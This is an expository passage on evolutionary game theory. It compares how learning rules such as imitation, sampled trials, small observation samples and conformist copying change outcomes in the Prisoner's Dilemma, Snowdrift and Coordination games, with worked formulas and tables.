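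For an agent who expects the opponent to reason identically, the same calculation moves the Snowdrift mix from 0.33 to about 0.62 and the tipping point of the Coordination game from 0.67 to about 0.38. Snowdrift still has one stable mix, and Coordination still has two stable outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the reversal happens in every game where one strategy is better whatever the opponent does, including games in which that strategy is cooperation. Their result concerns a way of updating beliefs in which a higher payoff can count against a strategy. Universal defection therefore depends on the assumption that people favour what earns more on average, as well as on the payoff table.

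### Why a third strategy can separate the rules

The agreement between best response and the replicator equation can fail almost completely once there are three strategies. Golman and Page prove this with a family of games that depends on a number N. For N = 5 the payoffs are:

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 1 | -5 | -0.2 |
| Play 2 | -123 | 2 | 2 |
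| Play 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a third of the population plays each strategy. Strategy 1 then earns -1.4 on average, strategy 2 earns about -39.7 and strategy 3 earns 0. Under best response, everyone who reconsiders adopts strategy 3. The other two shrink in the same proportion, so strategy 1 keeps losing to strategy 2 and never becomes the best choice. Strategy 2 loses heavily only when it meets strategy 1, so it earns more than 0 once fewer than 1.6 per cent of people play strategy 1. From then on, everyone who reconsiders adopts strategy 2, until the whole population plays it.

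Under the replicator equation, strategy 1 grows from the start because its payoff of -1.4 is far above the population's average of -13.7. Strategy 2's share collapses almost at once, after which strategy 1 earns more than strategy 3 and takes over.

The proof covers every starting point where strategies 1 and 2 each have a share above 1/N. These make up 36 per cent of all starting points for N = 5 and 96 per cent for N = 100, so when N is large the two rules can be made to disagree from almost any starting point. In this family, best response leads to the better outcome, where everyone earns 2 instead of 1.

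Golman and Page concede that such games are unlikely to arise in the real world, and offer a more recognisable version of the stag hunt. Hunting hare always earns 2. Hunting stag earns N + 1 with another stag hunter and 1 otherwise. The fourth strategy is a failed attempt at cooperation, which the third exploits, taking N² from it at each meeting. With only the hare and stag strategies, the tipping point under both rules is a 1/N share of stag hunters. With all four strategies and a large N, best response almost always leads everyone to hunt hare, while the replicator equation almost always leads everyone to hunt stag.

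The predators cause the difference. Preying earns the most at first, so under best response everybody takes it up. By the time the prey are too rare to support the predators, the stag hunters are also too rare to find each other, and hunting hare is the best choice left. Under the replicator equation, the share of stag hunters keeps growing because they earn more than the average, even while preying earns the most.

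Disagreement this large is not typical of games with three strategies. Golman and Page also examine a coordination game that Haruvy and Stahl used in experiments, in which the two rules lead to different equilibria from only a small fraction of starting points. In general, the rules can disagree because, with three strategies, the second best can earn more than the average, so it grows under the replicator equation while best response gives it no new users. This can't happen with two strategies, because only the best one can earn more than the average.

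### How dominated strategies can survive

One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the rest of the population does, as defection does compared with cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The calculation with odds shows that monotone imitation eliminates strictly dominated strategies, however many strategies there are. The logarithm of the ratio of the dominating strategy's share to the dominated strategy's share grows at a rate of at least some fixed positive number, so the dominated strategy's share goes to zero. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, uses this argument to unify a series of earlier results.

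The result weakens when only a mixture of strategies does better than the dominated one. In an example adapted from Viossat's, one strategy earns 0 against left and 4 against right, another earns 4 and 0, and a third earns 1.9 against both. Playing the first two with equal probability earns 2 against either, so this mixture dominates the third. But suppose strategies spread in proportion to the square root of their payoffs, so that each extra gain has less effect, and opponents alternate between left and right. The first two strategies then grow at an average rate of 1 and the third at 1.38, so the dominated strategy takes over. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, identified the condition on growth rates that prevents this, and showed that rules violating it let dominated strategies survive in some games. The problem cannot arise with two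 strategies, since a mixture of cooperating and defecting beats cooperating only if defecting does.

A strategy can survive under the Smith and Brown-von Neumann-Nash rules even when a single other strategy dominates it. Hofbauer and Sandholm start from a game of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it, so the population cycles forever. They add an exact copy of Scissors, and the users of Scissors divide evenly between the original and the copy. They then lower the copy's payoff slightly, so that the original dominates it. The share of people using the copy still rises above one sixth again and again as the population cycles.

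The copy survives because the population never settles. People keep leaving it for the original, but whenever both versions of Scissors earn more than Rock or Paper, people using the worse strategy move into both. Once a population under such a rule comes to rest, nobody can gain by switching, so a dominated strategy such as the copy has no users left. A population with two strategies always comes to rest if it changes smoothly, because its state is a single number, x. To cycle, x would have to pass through the same value both rising and falling, but D(x) has only one sign at each value, so x can move in only one direction there.

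Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that dominated strategies can also survive under pure copying. In one of their rules, a person meets several others, lists the strategies they use and picks one from the list at random. Someone who meets one user of Rock and four of Paper is then as likely to consider Rock as Paper, which favours rare strategies. In games with four strategies, a dominated strategy can survive under this rule even if people switch only to a strategy that earns more. With two strategies it still dies out, because nobody ever leaves the dominating strategy.

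This protection fails if people neither compare payoffs nor meet the two strategies in proportion to their numbers. Suppose people meet a second person if the first uses their own strategy, and copy whoever uses the other strategy with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma as given, cooperation still disappears. But if everyone earns 10 more in every case, the payoffs of cooperators and defectors differ little in relative terms, and the second attempt matters more than the payoff difference. When defectors are common, they often meet each other first and try again, so they find cooperators more often than they would if they met people in proportion to their numbers. The population settles at about 44 per cent cooperators, although D(x) is still -1 everywhere.

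Real people often violate these assumptions when they learn from others, so the next sections drop them one at a time. They start with the assumption about average payoffs, because hardly anyone can observe an average. They then consider popularity, personal standards, mistakes and chance, in that order, and finally drop the assumption of a single population that mixes at random.

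## Learning from a few payoffs or a few observations

Under Premise 2, people who reconsider their strategy can tell what cooperators and defectors earn on average. A driver in a snowstorm does not know these averages, but may know how last night went for a neighbour, remember a few earlier storms, or have noticed whether the last few people on the road got out to shovel. Each kind of evidence suggests a different learning rule, and each rule can change the outcomes of the three games even when the payoffs stay the same.

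Having little evidence does not by itself change the outcome. Proportional imitation leads to the replicator equation even when people compare single payoffs, because the chance of copying is proportional to the payoff gap. The rules in this section lack that proportionality.

### Copying whoever did better last time

Under "imitate if better", the rule in the textbook's first model, a person who reconsiders their strategy picks another person at random and copies them if their latest payoff was higher, however small the gap. Izquierdo and Izquierdo, in *Stochastic approximation to understand simple simulation models*, derived the equation for this rule with two strategies. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, identified every rest point possible under the rule in two-strategy games and extended the analysis to more strategies.

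Let w be the chance that a random cooperator did better in the latest game than a random defector. No two payoffs in any of the three tables are equal, so the defector did better with probability 1 - w. Cooperators and defectors meet in proportion to x(1 - x), which gives

dx/dt = x(1 - x)[w - (1 - w)] = x(1 - x)(2w - 1)

Cooperation therefore spreads when cooperators do better more than half the time, even if they lose heavily in the remaining cases.

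In the Snowdrift game, a driver who waited earned 5 if they met a shoveller, more than any shoveller can earn, and 0 if they met another waiting driver, less than any shoveller. Whether a waiting driver earned more than a shoveller therefore depends only on whom the waiting driver met, so w = 1 - x and the bracket becomes 1 - 2x. The stable mix moves from 1/3 to 1/2.

In the Coordination game, the comparison depends only on whom the deer hunter met. A deer hunter who met another earned 5, more than any hare hunter, while one who met a hare hunter earned 0, less than any hare hunter. So w = x and the bracket is 2x - 1, which moves the tipping point from 2/3 to 1/2 and makes the two basins equally wide.

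The Prisoner's Dilemma still ends in universal defection. If the cooperator and the defector met the same kind of partner, the defector did better, with 4 against 3 or 1 against 0. If they met different kinds, the one who met a cooperator did better. Each is equally likely to have done so, so these cases cancel out. If x is the share of cooperators and w is the chance that the cooperator did better, then 2w - 1 = -[x² + (1 - x)²], which is negative for every x. If 600 cooperators and 400 defectors all reconsider once, about 182 cooperators and 58 defectors switch, for a net loss of about 125 cooperators. Under proportional imitation, the net loss is 60.

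Izquierdo and Izquierdo write the equation for any payoffs using only the signs of payoff differences. With sign(z) equal to 1, 0 or -1 when z is positive, zero or negative, it reads

dx/dt = x(1 - x)[a·x² + b·(1 - x)² + c·x(1 - x)]

where a = sign(R - T), b = sign(S - P) and c = sign(S - T) + sign(R - P). In all three running games S is below T and R is above P, so c is zero. Since only signs enter, raising the payoff of a shared deer from 5 to 50 has no effect on the tipping point of 1/2. Under proportional imitation, the same change would lower the tipping point from 67 to about 4 per cent.

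Between the old and the new rest points, the action with the lower average payoff spreads. When 60 per cent hunt deer, deer hunters average 3.0 and hare hunters 3.2, but deer hunting still spreads because 60 per cent of deer hunters have just earned 5. Schlag objected that "imitate if better" can lead a population towards the worse action, and here it does so at first. But the population moves towards universal deer hunting, where everyone earns 5 instead of 2.

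Everyone gains in the Snowdrift game as well. At a share of 1/2, shovellers average 2 and waiting drivers 2.5, so waiting is the better strategy. But half of the waiting drivers have just earned 0 and are ready to copy any shoveller they see. The population averages 2.25, compared with 5/3 at the Nash equilibrium. This improvement depends on people not noticing how much more the other half of the waiting drivers earned.

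The rule also responds to payoff changes that leave D(x) the same. Suppose that everyone in the Snowdrift game earns an extra 3.5 whenever their partner waits. Shovellers then earn 3 if their partner shovels and 4.5 if their partner waits, while waiting drivers earn 5 and 3.5. D(x) is still 1 - 3x, so the replicator equation still leads to a mix at 1/3. But a shoveller now does better than a waiting driver only if both met someone who waited, which has probability (1 - x)². The population settles where this probability is one half, at x ≈ 0.29. Loginov shows that the only possible mixed rest points under this rule in games with two strategies are 1/2 and approximately 0.29, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.71.

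Like cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy in a game with more strategies dies out if another single strategy strictly dominates it. Loginov proves that this holds even though people cannot tell whether someone did well through a good strategy or through luck with a bad one. In one of his examples, a strategy survives when only a mixture of others dominates it. He also proves that any strategy that is the unique best reply to itself takes over once more than about 71 per cent of the population use it, whatever the other strategies and their payoffs.

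All of this assumes a large population. In a small one, the Snowdrift mix eventually ends with everyone defecting. The last cooperator can switch, but the last defector meets only cooperators, earns the highest payoff in the table and never switches. In a Hawk-Dove version with the same payoff order, Izquierdo and Izquierdo started with half the population as hawks (defectors) and let one player reconsider after each round. After 100 rounds, the chance that only hawks remained was 46 per cent among six players and 0.6 per cent among twelve.

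### Trying each strategy a few times

*Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1998) opens with the example of someone who has just moved to a town and needs a route to work. The newcomer may try each road a few times and keep the one that was fastest on average. This requires knowing which roads exist, but not how travel time depends on other drivers. The newcomer could also ask people who already use each road, which turns the procedure into social learning, but Osborne and Rubinstein point out that a road may have no users.

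In each game, a person who reconsiders their strategy tries cooperating k times and defecting k times, each time with a new random partner, and adopts the strategy that earned more on average. Asking k cooperators and k defectors what they each earned in one game gives the same information. We assume the person tosses a coin if the averages are equal.

Osborne and Rubinstein looked for shares at which this procedure reproduces itself. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, turned their idea into an equation of motion. Let w(x) be the chance that the trials favour cooperating when the cooperator share is x. The trials don't depend on a person's current strategy, so u = w and v = 1 - w in the equation for switches, and

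dx/dt = (1 - x)w(x) - x[1 - w(x)] = w(x) - x

At a rest point, the share of people whose trials favour cooperating equals the share who already cooperate. The main difference from copying is that both strategies get the same number of trials, even if nearly everyone uses the same one.

With one trial of each strategy (k = 1), w is the same probability as under the previous rule. In the Snowdrift game w = 1 - x, so dx/dt = 1 - 2x and the population again settles at 1/2. In the Coordination game w = x, so dx/dt = 0 and every share is a rest point. Osborne and Rubinstein found this for a payoff table with the same payoff order. Individuals keep changing strategies, but at every share equal numbers switch in each direction.

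In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who tries each strategy once gets a higher payoff from cooperating only if they met a cooperator when they cooperated and a defector when they defected. If x is the fraction of cooperators, this happens with probability w = x(1 - x), which gives dx/dt = -x². Cooperation therefore disappears, but more and more slowly. Starting from 90 per cent cooperators, the population reaches 10 per cent after about nine reconsiderations per person and 1 per cent after about 99.

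### Why a second trial can rescue cooperation

Trying each strategy twice instead of once makes universal defection unstable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a tiny share ε of the population cooperates. A person who tries cooperating twice has a chance of about 2ε of meeting one cooperator. That person then averages 1.5 (3 and 0) from cooperating and almost certainly 1 from defecting. So about 2ε of the people who reconsider choose to cooperate, which is more than the current share ε, and cooperation spreads.

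*Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) gives the general condition for universal defection to be unstable when players try each action k times, with k ≥ 2. Cooperating once with a cooperator and k - 1 times with defectors must earn more in total than defecting k times against defectors, which means R + (k - 1)S > kP. Equivalently, the relative loss from cooperating with a defector, l = (P - S)/(R - P), must be less than 1/(k - 1). If l > 1/(k - 1), universal defection is stable. With the running payoffs l is 1/2, so universal defection is unstable for k = 2 and stable for k ≥ 4, while k = 3 is exactly at the threshold.

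To find where the population settles for k = 2, let i be the number of cooperators met in the two cooperating trials and j the number met in the two defecting trials. Cooperating earns 3i in total and defecting earns 2 + 3j, so cooperating comes out ahead exactly when i is larger than j. This happens if i = 1 and j = 0, or if i = 2 and j is at most 1. Therefore

w(x) = 2x(1 - x)³ + x²(1 - x²)

This equals x when x is about 0.28, and the population moves there from any mixed starting point. Defectors still earn 1 more than cooperators on average, as they do at any share of cooperators. The average payoff is 1.56, compared with 1 if everyone defected.

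Let g = (T - R)/(R - P) be the relative gain from defecting against a cooperator. Arigapudi and colleagues prove more generally that if both g and l are below 1/(k - 1), the population settles at a share of cooperators between 28 and 50 per cent from any starting mix of cooperators and defectors. Cooperating then does better in the trials exactly when i is larger than j. The two numbers follow the same distribution and can tie, so i is larger less than half the time, which keeps the share below 50 per cent. Ties become rarer as k grows, so the share of cooperators rises with k.

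For any fixed payoffs, universal defection is the only outcome once k is large enough, so this rise does not mean that better evidence helps cooperation in a given game. The result covers a smaller range of payoffs as k grows. With eleven trials of each strategy, g and l must both be below 1/10, so cooperating must reduce a player's payoff very little compared with the gain from mutual cooperation.

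Arigapudi and colleagues show that with two or three trials, the population settles at between 24 and 33 per cent cooperation if l is below 1/(k - 1), however large the gain g from defecting against a cooperator. They argue that people are likely to stop after so few trials because each trial of a bad strategy costs money and longer records are harder to compare. They note that the predictions come close to the average of 37 per cent cooperation in laboratory experiments.

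### The same trials in the other two games

With two trials of each strategy in the Snowdrift game, shovelling earns 2 + 2i in total and waiting earns 5j. Shovelling comes out ahead if both waiting trials met someone who waited, or if one of them met a shoveller while both shovelling trials did too. The chance of this is

w(x) = (1 - x)² + 2x³(1 - x)

This equals x at about 0.42, so the stable mix has about 42 per cent shovellers, more than under the replicator equation but fewer than with a single trial.

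The Coordination game changes more. Hunting deer earns 5i in total and hunting hare earns 4 + 2j, so deer hunting comes out ahead if i = 2, or if i = 1 and j = 0. This gives w(x) = x² + 2x(1 - x)³, and

dx/dt = x(1 - x)[2(1 - x)² - 1]

The bracket is positive when x is below 1 - 1/√2, or about 0.29, and negative above it. Both uniform states are unstable, and every mixed population moves to 29 per cent deer hunters. At that share, 41 per cent of meetings are between a deer hunter and a hare hunter, and the average payoff is about 2.26.

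Neither uniform state is stable, because one meeting with someone using the rare strategy can lead a person to adopt it. When almost everyone hunts hare, a person who tries deer twice and meets one deer hunter averages 2.5 from deer, against 2 from hare. When almost everyone hunts deer, a person who tries deer twice and meets one hare hunter also averages 2.5 from deer, but hare now yields 4. In both cases the chance of such a meeting is about twice the share of people who use the rare strategy, so more people adopt that strategy than currently use it.

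Arigapudi and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test for any game. When there are two strategies and at least two trials of each, a uniform state is unstable if one meeting with a user of the rare strategy can reverse the comparison, either by making the rare strategy look good or by making the common one look bad. For this to happen under universal hare hunting, one lucky deer trial has to earn more than k hares (5 > 2k), which is true only for k = 2. Under universal deer hunting, k hares have to be worth more than k - 1 shared deer (4k > 5(k - 1)), which is true up to k = 4. At k = 5 the two sides are equal, and breaking the tie with a coin toss still leaves the state unstable.

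Solving w(x) = x for other numbers of trials gives the following outcomes for the running payoffs, with a normal approximation for 100 trials:

| Trials of each strategy | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperators | Snowdrift: shovellers | Coordination: deer hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | Every share is a rest point |
| 2 | 28% | 42% | 29% |
| 3 | 14% | 44% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 42% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 91% |
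| 100 | 0% | 36% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 71% |
| Averages known exactly | 0% | 33% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 67% |

With three to five trials, hare hunting takes over from every mixed start, even if 95 per cent of the population hunt deer. With six trials, universal deer hunting becomes stable again, but the population reaches it only if more than about 91 per cent hunt deer at the start. A hare hunter's payoffs of 4 and 2 vary less than a deer hunter's 5 and 0, so unlucky trials hurt deer hunting more.

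In the Snowdrift game, the share of people who shovel is still 36 per cent with 100 trials of each strategy. At a share of 1/3, both strategies earn the same on average, so about half of the people who reconsider find that shovelling did better. Because that is more than the third who currently shovel, the share rises until waiting has a large enough lead to bring the proportion who find shovelling better down to the share who shovel. The lead needed shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. Osborne and Rubinstein prove that the rest points approach a Nash equilibrium as the number of trials grows. In games with a single symmetric equilibrium, such as the Snowdrift game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, they must approach that equilibrium.

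Better-informed people can therefore end up worse off. Osborne and Rubinstein give one example, and the Prisoner's Dilemma in the table is another. The average payoff falls from 1.56 with two trials of each strategy to 1.29 with three and 1 with four. Each person gains by knowing more about which strategy has the higher payoff, but others lose when that person then defects.

### More players or more strategies

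Sethi shows that a dominated strategy can also stay in use when players try each strategy only once, if the game has more players or more strategies. In his three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector earns 1, 3 or 5 when none, one or both of the other players cooperate, and a cooperator earns 0, 2 or 4. Cooperating therefore earns more only if the player met more cooperators when cooperating than when defecting. Each strategy is tested against two partners, as it is in two trials of the two-player game, so the equation is the same as for k = 2 and the population again settles at 28 per cent cooperators.

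Sethi also examines a book exchange game that Osborne and Rubinstein devised. Two people own two books each, value each of their own at 1 and each of the other person's at 3, and decide independently how many to give away. Giving a book away always lowers the giver's payoff by 1, so keeping both is the dominant choice. When people try each option once, the state in which nobody gives anything is unstable. Sethi finds a stable state in which about 52 per cent keep both books, 28 per cent give one and 20 per cent give two.

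Dominated strategies survive because people credit a strategy with a payoff that was partly due to their partner's choice, as when someone tries cooperating against one partner and defecting against another. Osborne and Rubinstein assume that players either don't know how the outcome depends on the other player's choice or overlook its importance. Anyone who knew and understood the Prisoner's Dilemma payoff table would see that defecting would have earned 1 more in each trial where they cooperated.

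### Watching what a few people do

People who know the payoffs may not know how many others cooperate. They can still use the best response rule by watching a small random sample of k people and assuming that the whole population cooperates at the same rate. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2025) analyses this sampling version for coordination games. The equation is again dx/dt = w(x) - x, where w(x) is now the chance that cooperating is the best response to the sample.

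In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to every sample, so w = 0 and dx/dt = -x, as under best response with full information. People who see a small sample can misjudge only how many others cooperate, and in this game the better strategy doesn't depend on that number.

In the Snowdrift game, shovelling is the best response if fewer than a third of the people in the sample shovel. For k = 2, this happens only when neither person in the sample shovels, so w = (1 - x)². The population settles where (1 - x)² = x, which gives x = (3 - √5)/2, or about 38 per cent shovellers.

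In the Coordination game, hunting deer is the best response only if more than two thirds of the sample hunt deer. With a sample of two, both people have to be deer hunters, so w = x² and dx/dt = -x(1 - x). The share of deer hunters falls from every mixed starting point. Even if 95 per cent of the population hunt deer, almost 10 per cent of those who reconsider see at least one hare hunter and choose hare, while only 5 per cent currently hunt hare. Eventually everyone hunts hare and earns 2 instead of 5.

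The outcomes for other sample sizes, if people toss a coin whenever the sample makes both strategies equally good, are:

| People observed | Snowdrift: shovellers | Coordination: deer hunters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Every share is a rest point |
| 2 | 38% | 0% |
| 3 | 41% | 0% |
| 4 | 43% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 77% |
| 5 | 38% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 87% |
| 100 | 35% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 69% |
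| True share known | 33% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 67% |

The numbers don't move steadily towards the last row because a sample contains a whole number of people. Someone who watches four people needs to see three deer hunters, or 75 per cent, to hunt deer. Someone who watches five needs to see four, or 80 per cent, since three out of five is too few. The tipping point is therefore higher with five observations than with four.

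Samples give the correct share on average, but sampling errors still shift the equilibrium because people respond only to whether their sample falls above or below the threshold. At the Nash equilibrium of the Coordination game, where two thirds hunt deer, a large sample falls on either side of the threshold about equally often, so only about half of those who reconsider choose deer. This is less than the two thirds who already hunt deer, so the share falls. The tipping point therefore lies above 2/3.

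### When some people see more than others

In the Coordination game, no sample of two or more people produces a stable mix if everyone observes the same number of people. Arigapudi and colleagues prove this for every coordination game with two strategies. Their proof uses the slope of w(x), which measures how strongly the choices of people who reconsider respond to a change in the share. If the slope at a rest point is above 1, raising the share of deer hunters by one percentage point raises the share choosing deer among people who reconsider by more than one point, so the deviation grows. Since w rises from 0 to 1 as x does, its average slope is 1. With equal sample sizes, the slope has a single peak, and a mixed rest point lies close enough to the peak for the slope there to be above 1.

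If some people have small samples and others large ones, the slope can have two peaks, and a rest point can lie in the dip between them. Suppose that 55 per cent of the population watch two people before choosing, while the other 45 per cent watch so many that they know the share almost exactly. When more than two thirds hunt deer, the well-informed people all choose deer. The others choose deer only if both people they watch do, so

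w(x) = 0.45 + 0.55x²

This equals x at about 0.82, where the slope is 0.9, so small deviations die out. From any mixed start above 2/3, the population settles at 82 per cent deer hunters, and about 30 per cent of meetings pair a deer hunter with a hare hunter. From any start below 2/3, everyone ends up hunting hare.

This stable mix exists in the running example only if 50 to 60 per cent of the population have samples of two. Universal deer hunting is stable if the share is below 50 per cent, and hare hunting takes over from any mixed starting point if it is above 60 per cent. Arigapudi and colleagues also find a stable mix in a slightly different coordination game when 50 to 60 per cent of the population have samples of two and the rest have very large samples. They prove that every coordination game with two strategies has a stable mix for some combination of sample sizes, except when the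 two strategies are exactly balanced, so that the tipping point is 1/2.

This kind of state is not a Nash equilibrium, because hare hunters would earn more by hunting deer. When 82 per cent of people hunt deer, deer hunters average about 4.1 and hare hunters 3.6. About a third of the people with small samples choose hare and earn that much less. Arigapudi and colleagues offer two explanations for why they don't start watching more people. Newcomers with little experience may keep arriving, like first-time buyers in a housing market who deal with professional investors. People may also trust small samples too much, a bias that psychologists call the law of small numbers.

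The evidence from markets is indirect. Arigapudi and colleagues cite a study of Dutch house sales in which many sellers listed their homes at prices so low that only very impatient people would profit from them. This fits a population in which some sellers rely on a few anecdotes, but the data do not separate inexperienced sellers from professionals. They also cite wholesale auctions of used cars, where bargaining fails about 35 per cent of the time when the highest bid is below the seller's reserve price. According to the auction study, only a small part of the resulting losses arises because buyers and sellers don't know each other's valuations. Unequal samples could explain some of the rest, but the auction data don't show how many past sales each trader had seen.

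## Copying the majority

Under Premise 3, the only advantage a strategy gets from being common is that it has more users for others to copy. In the last section, people watched a few others to work out which strategy would give them a higher payoff. They could instead copy what most of those others did. Molleman and colleagues point out that newcomers to a group often can't find out what others earn, and that imitating the majority can then be a good substitute for imitating the successful.

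### What makes a learner conformist

Conformist learners adopt the more common strategy with a probability greater than its share of the population, regardless of its payoff. *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity* (Denton, Ram and colleagues) uses this definition and calls the opposite tendency anticonformity.

Conformists adopt the majority's behaviour with a probability higher than its share of the population. Under unbiased copying, people copy one random person, so the probability equals the share. If 600 of 1,000 people cooperate, on average 60 per cent of those who copy a random person will cooperate too. Most of them join the majority, but the share of cooperators stays the same. Every share is therefore a rest point under unbiased copying, and the share changes only by chance.

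A simple conformist rule goes back to Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. A person who reconsiders looks at three random people and does what at least two of them do. All three cooperate with probability x³ and exactly two with probability 3x²(1 - x), so the chance of choosing to cooperate is 3x² - 2x³. At x = 0.6 this is 0.648, so if all 1,000 people reconsidered once, about 648 would cooperate afterwards. As with the trials in the last section, the share changes by this chance minus x:

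dx/dt = 3x² - 2x³ - x = x(1 - x)(2x - 1)

The share of cooperators rises if it is above one half and falls if it is below.

Some authors use "conformity" to mean something other than copying the majority. In *Cultural tightness and social cohesion under evolving norms* (2025), it is a preference that forms part of the payoff. The Snowdrift game then has two stable outcomes, but people still learn by imitating those with higher payoffs. Deer hunters also gain from doing what others do, whereas a conformist learner may copy the majority without gaining anything from it.

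Dong, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas*, study pairs who play the same game repeatedly, and call players conformists if they tend to repeat their opponent's previous move. The best-known example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It protects cooperation by making defection less profitable. With the running payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of tit-for-tat players resists every strategy that sometimes opens with defection, as long as pairs play more than 1.5 rounds on average.

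### Conformism as an added game

Suppose that people follow the majority in a share g of all reconsiderations and compare payoffs in the rest. Molleman and colleagues represent the conformist part by a second game, in which two people who do the same thing earn s each and two who do different things earn nothing. A cooperator earns xs in this game on average and a defector (1 - x)s, so cooperating leads by s(2x - 1). Weighting the two games by how often people use each kind of learning gives the quantity whose sign now sets the direction of change, in place of D(x):

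(1 - g)D(x) + gs(2x - 1)

The majority-of-three rule supplies a value for s. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, proportional imitation changes the share by x(1 - x)D(x)/4 for each reconsideration per person, and the majority-of-three rule changes it by x(1 - x)(2x - 1). Mixing them gives

dx/dt = x(1 - x)[(1 - g)D(x)/4 + g(2x - 1)]

Multiplying the bracket by 4 gives the added-game formula with s = 4. An exact match in the other two games would need s = 5, because their highest and lowest payoffs differ by 5, but we use s = 4 in all three games to keep the strength of conformism the same.

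Universal cooperation is stable if gs is larger than (1 - g)(T - R), and universal defection is stable if gs is larger than (1 - g)(S - P). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, T - R is 1, so universal cooperation is stable when g is greater than 1/5. When only a few defectors remain, a defector who consults the majority almost certainly switches to cooperating. A cooperator who compares payoffs must first meet one of the few defectors, and then copies them with probability 1/4. Universal cooperation is therefore stable if conformist reconsiderations are more than a quarter as frequent as those based on payoffs.

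When half of all learning is conformist, the tipping point is at x = 0.625. A population with 70 per cent cooperators moves to universal cooperation, and one with 60 per cent moves to universal defection. Universal cooperation is stable here even though it is not a Nash equilibrium.

| Conformist share of learning | Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperators | Snowdrift: shovellers | Coordination: deer hunters |
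|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 33% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 67% |
| 10% | 0% | 26% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 63% |
| 25% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 88% | 0% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 59% |
| 50% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 63% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 60% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 55% |
| 100% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 50% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 50% | 0% or 100%, tipping point 50% |

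The Snowdrift game passes through three stages as g rises. Below g = 1/5, it keeps a stable mix, but the share of shovellers falls. Between 1/5 and 1/3, everyone ends up waiting in the car and earns nothing, whereas drivers who learn only from payoffs average 5/3. The combined payoffs in this range are ordered as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. At g = 1/4, for example, T = 3.75, R = 3.25, P = 1 and S = 0.75. Above 1/3, universal shovelling is also stable, and everyone earns 3 if enough people shovel at the start.

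Shovelling disappears first because shovellers are the minority in the original mix. If they were the majority, a moderate amount of conformism would eliminate waiting instead. For example, if the total labour cost is 2 instead of 4, the payoffs are R = 4, S = 3, T = 5 and P = 0, and three quarters of drivers shovel when people learn only from payoffs. With s = 4, universal shovelling becomes stable above g = 1/5 and universal waiting above g = 3/7. Between these two values, every mixed population ends with everyone shovelling.

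In the Coordination game, conformism only moves the tipping point, from 2/3 towards 1/2. This widens the basin of universal deer hunting, the better outcome. In the coordination game that Molleman and colleagues use, the same shift widens the basin of the worse outcome. Their D(x) is a fifth of the one here, so the tipping point is also 2/3, but everyone earns 0.2 when all use the strategy that needs a two-thirds majority, and 1 when all use the other. Conformism therefore favours whichever strategy has the smaller basin, whether or not it gives a higher payoff when everyone uses it.

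### How much conformism it takes

The thresholds depend heavily on s, which measures how strongly people respond to popularity compared with payoffs. The payoffs in Molleman and colleagues' evasion game are the Snowdrift payoffs used here divided by five, so their s of 0.2 corresponds to 1 here. With s = 1, the mix survives until half of learning is conformist, and everyone shovelling becomes stable only when more than two thirds is. With s = 5, the exact value for the majority-of-three rule in this game, the two thresholds fall to 1/6 and 2/7.

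Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, use the same kind of formula, a payoff term plus a conformist term proportional to 2x - 1. They conclude that conformism alone can keep cooperation stable only if it makes up more than half of learning. They consider this extremely unlikely, because a useful new practice could then never replace an established one.

The gap between one half and one fifth arises because Henrich and Boyd divide the payoff difference by its largest possible value. Without punishment, defectors always earn more by the same amount, so the scaled difference is always at its maximum. This is as if a cooperator who compares payoffs switched every time they met a defector, instead of one time in four. The scaling also removes the cost of cooperating from the condition, so their formula requires the same amount of conformism whatever the cost. Their verbal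 argument, that conformism can support cooperation when the cost is small, fits the version with a fixed s better.

The number of people a conformist observes affects the tipping point more than the threshold. If conformists know what the majority of the whole population does, instead of observing a sample of three, universal cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma still becomes stable at g = 1/5, because even a sample of three almost always has a majority of cooperators when defectors are very rare. But at g = 1/2 the tipping point falls from 62.5 to 50 per cent.

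Better-informed conformists can also keep a mix of cooperators and defectors stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If g is 15 per cent and more than half the population cooperates at the start, everyone who consults the majority chooses to cooperate, while those who compare payoffs drift towards defection. These two flows balance when about 71 per cent of the population cooperates, which gives an average payoff of 2.4.

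### Conformism in a group of thirty

The added game stands in for conformism. To check whether it captures everything important, Molleman and colleagues also built a model of 30 people in which two meet at random and one may copy the other. With probability g, the chance of copying depends on how common the two strategies are, and otherwise on their payoffs. People change strategy only by copying, so one strategy eventually takes over the group, an outcome called fixation.

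Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the payoffs 0.6, 0, 1 and 0.2. If 20 of the 30 people cooperate at the start, the standard fixation formula with their settings gives cooperation about a 3 per cent chance of taking over when all learning follows payoffs, and about a 73 per cent chance when half of it is conformist. Under unbiased copying, the chance would equal the starting share of cooperators, 67 per cent. Conformism raises the chance so much because it is about ten times stronger, relative to payoffs, than in their version of the added game.

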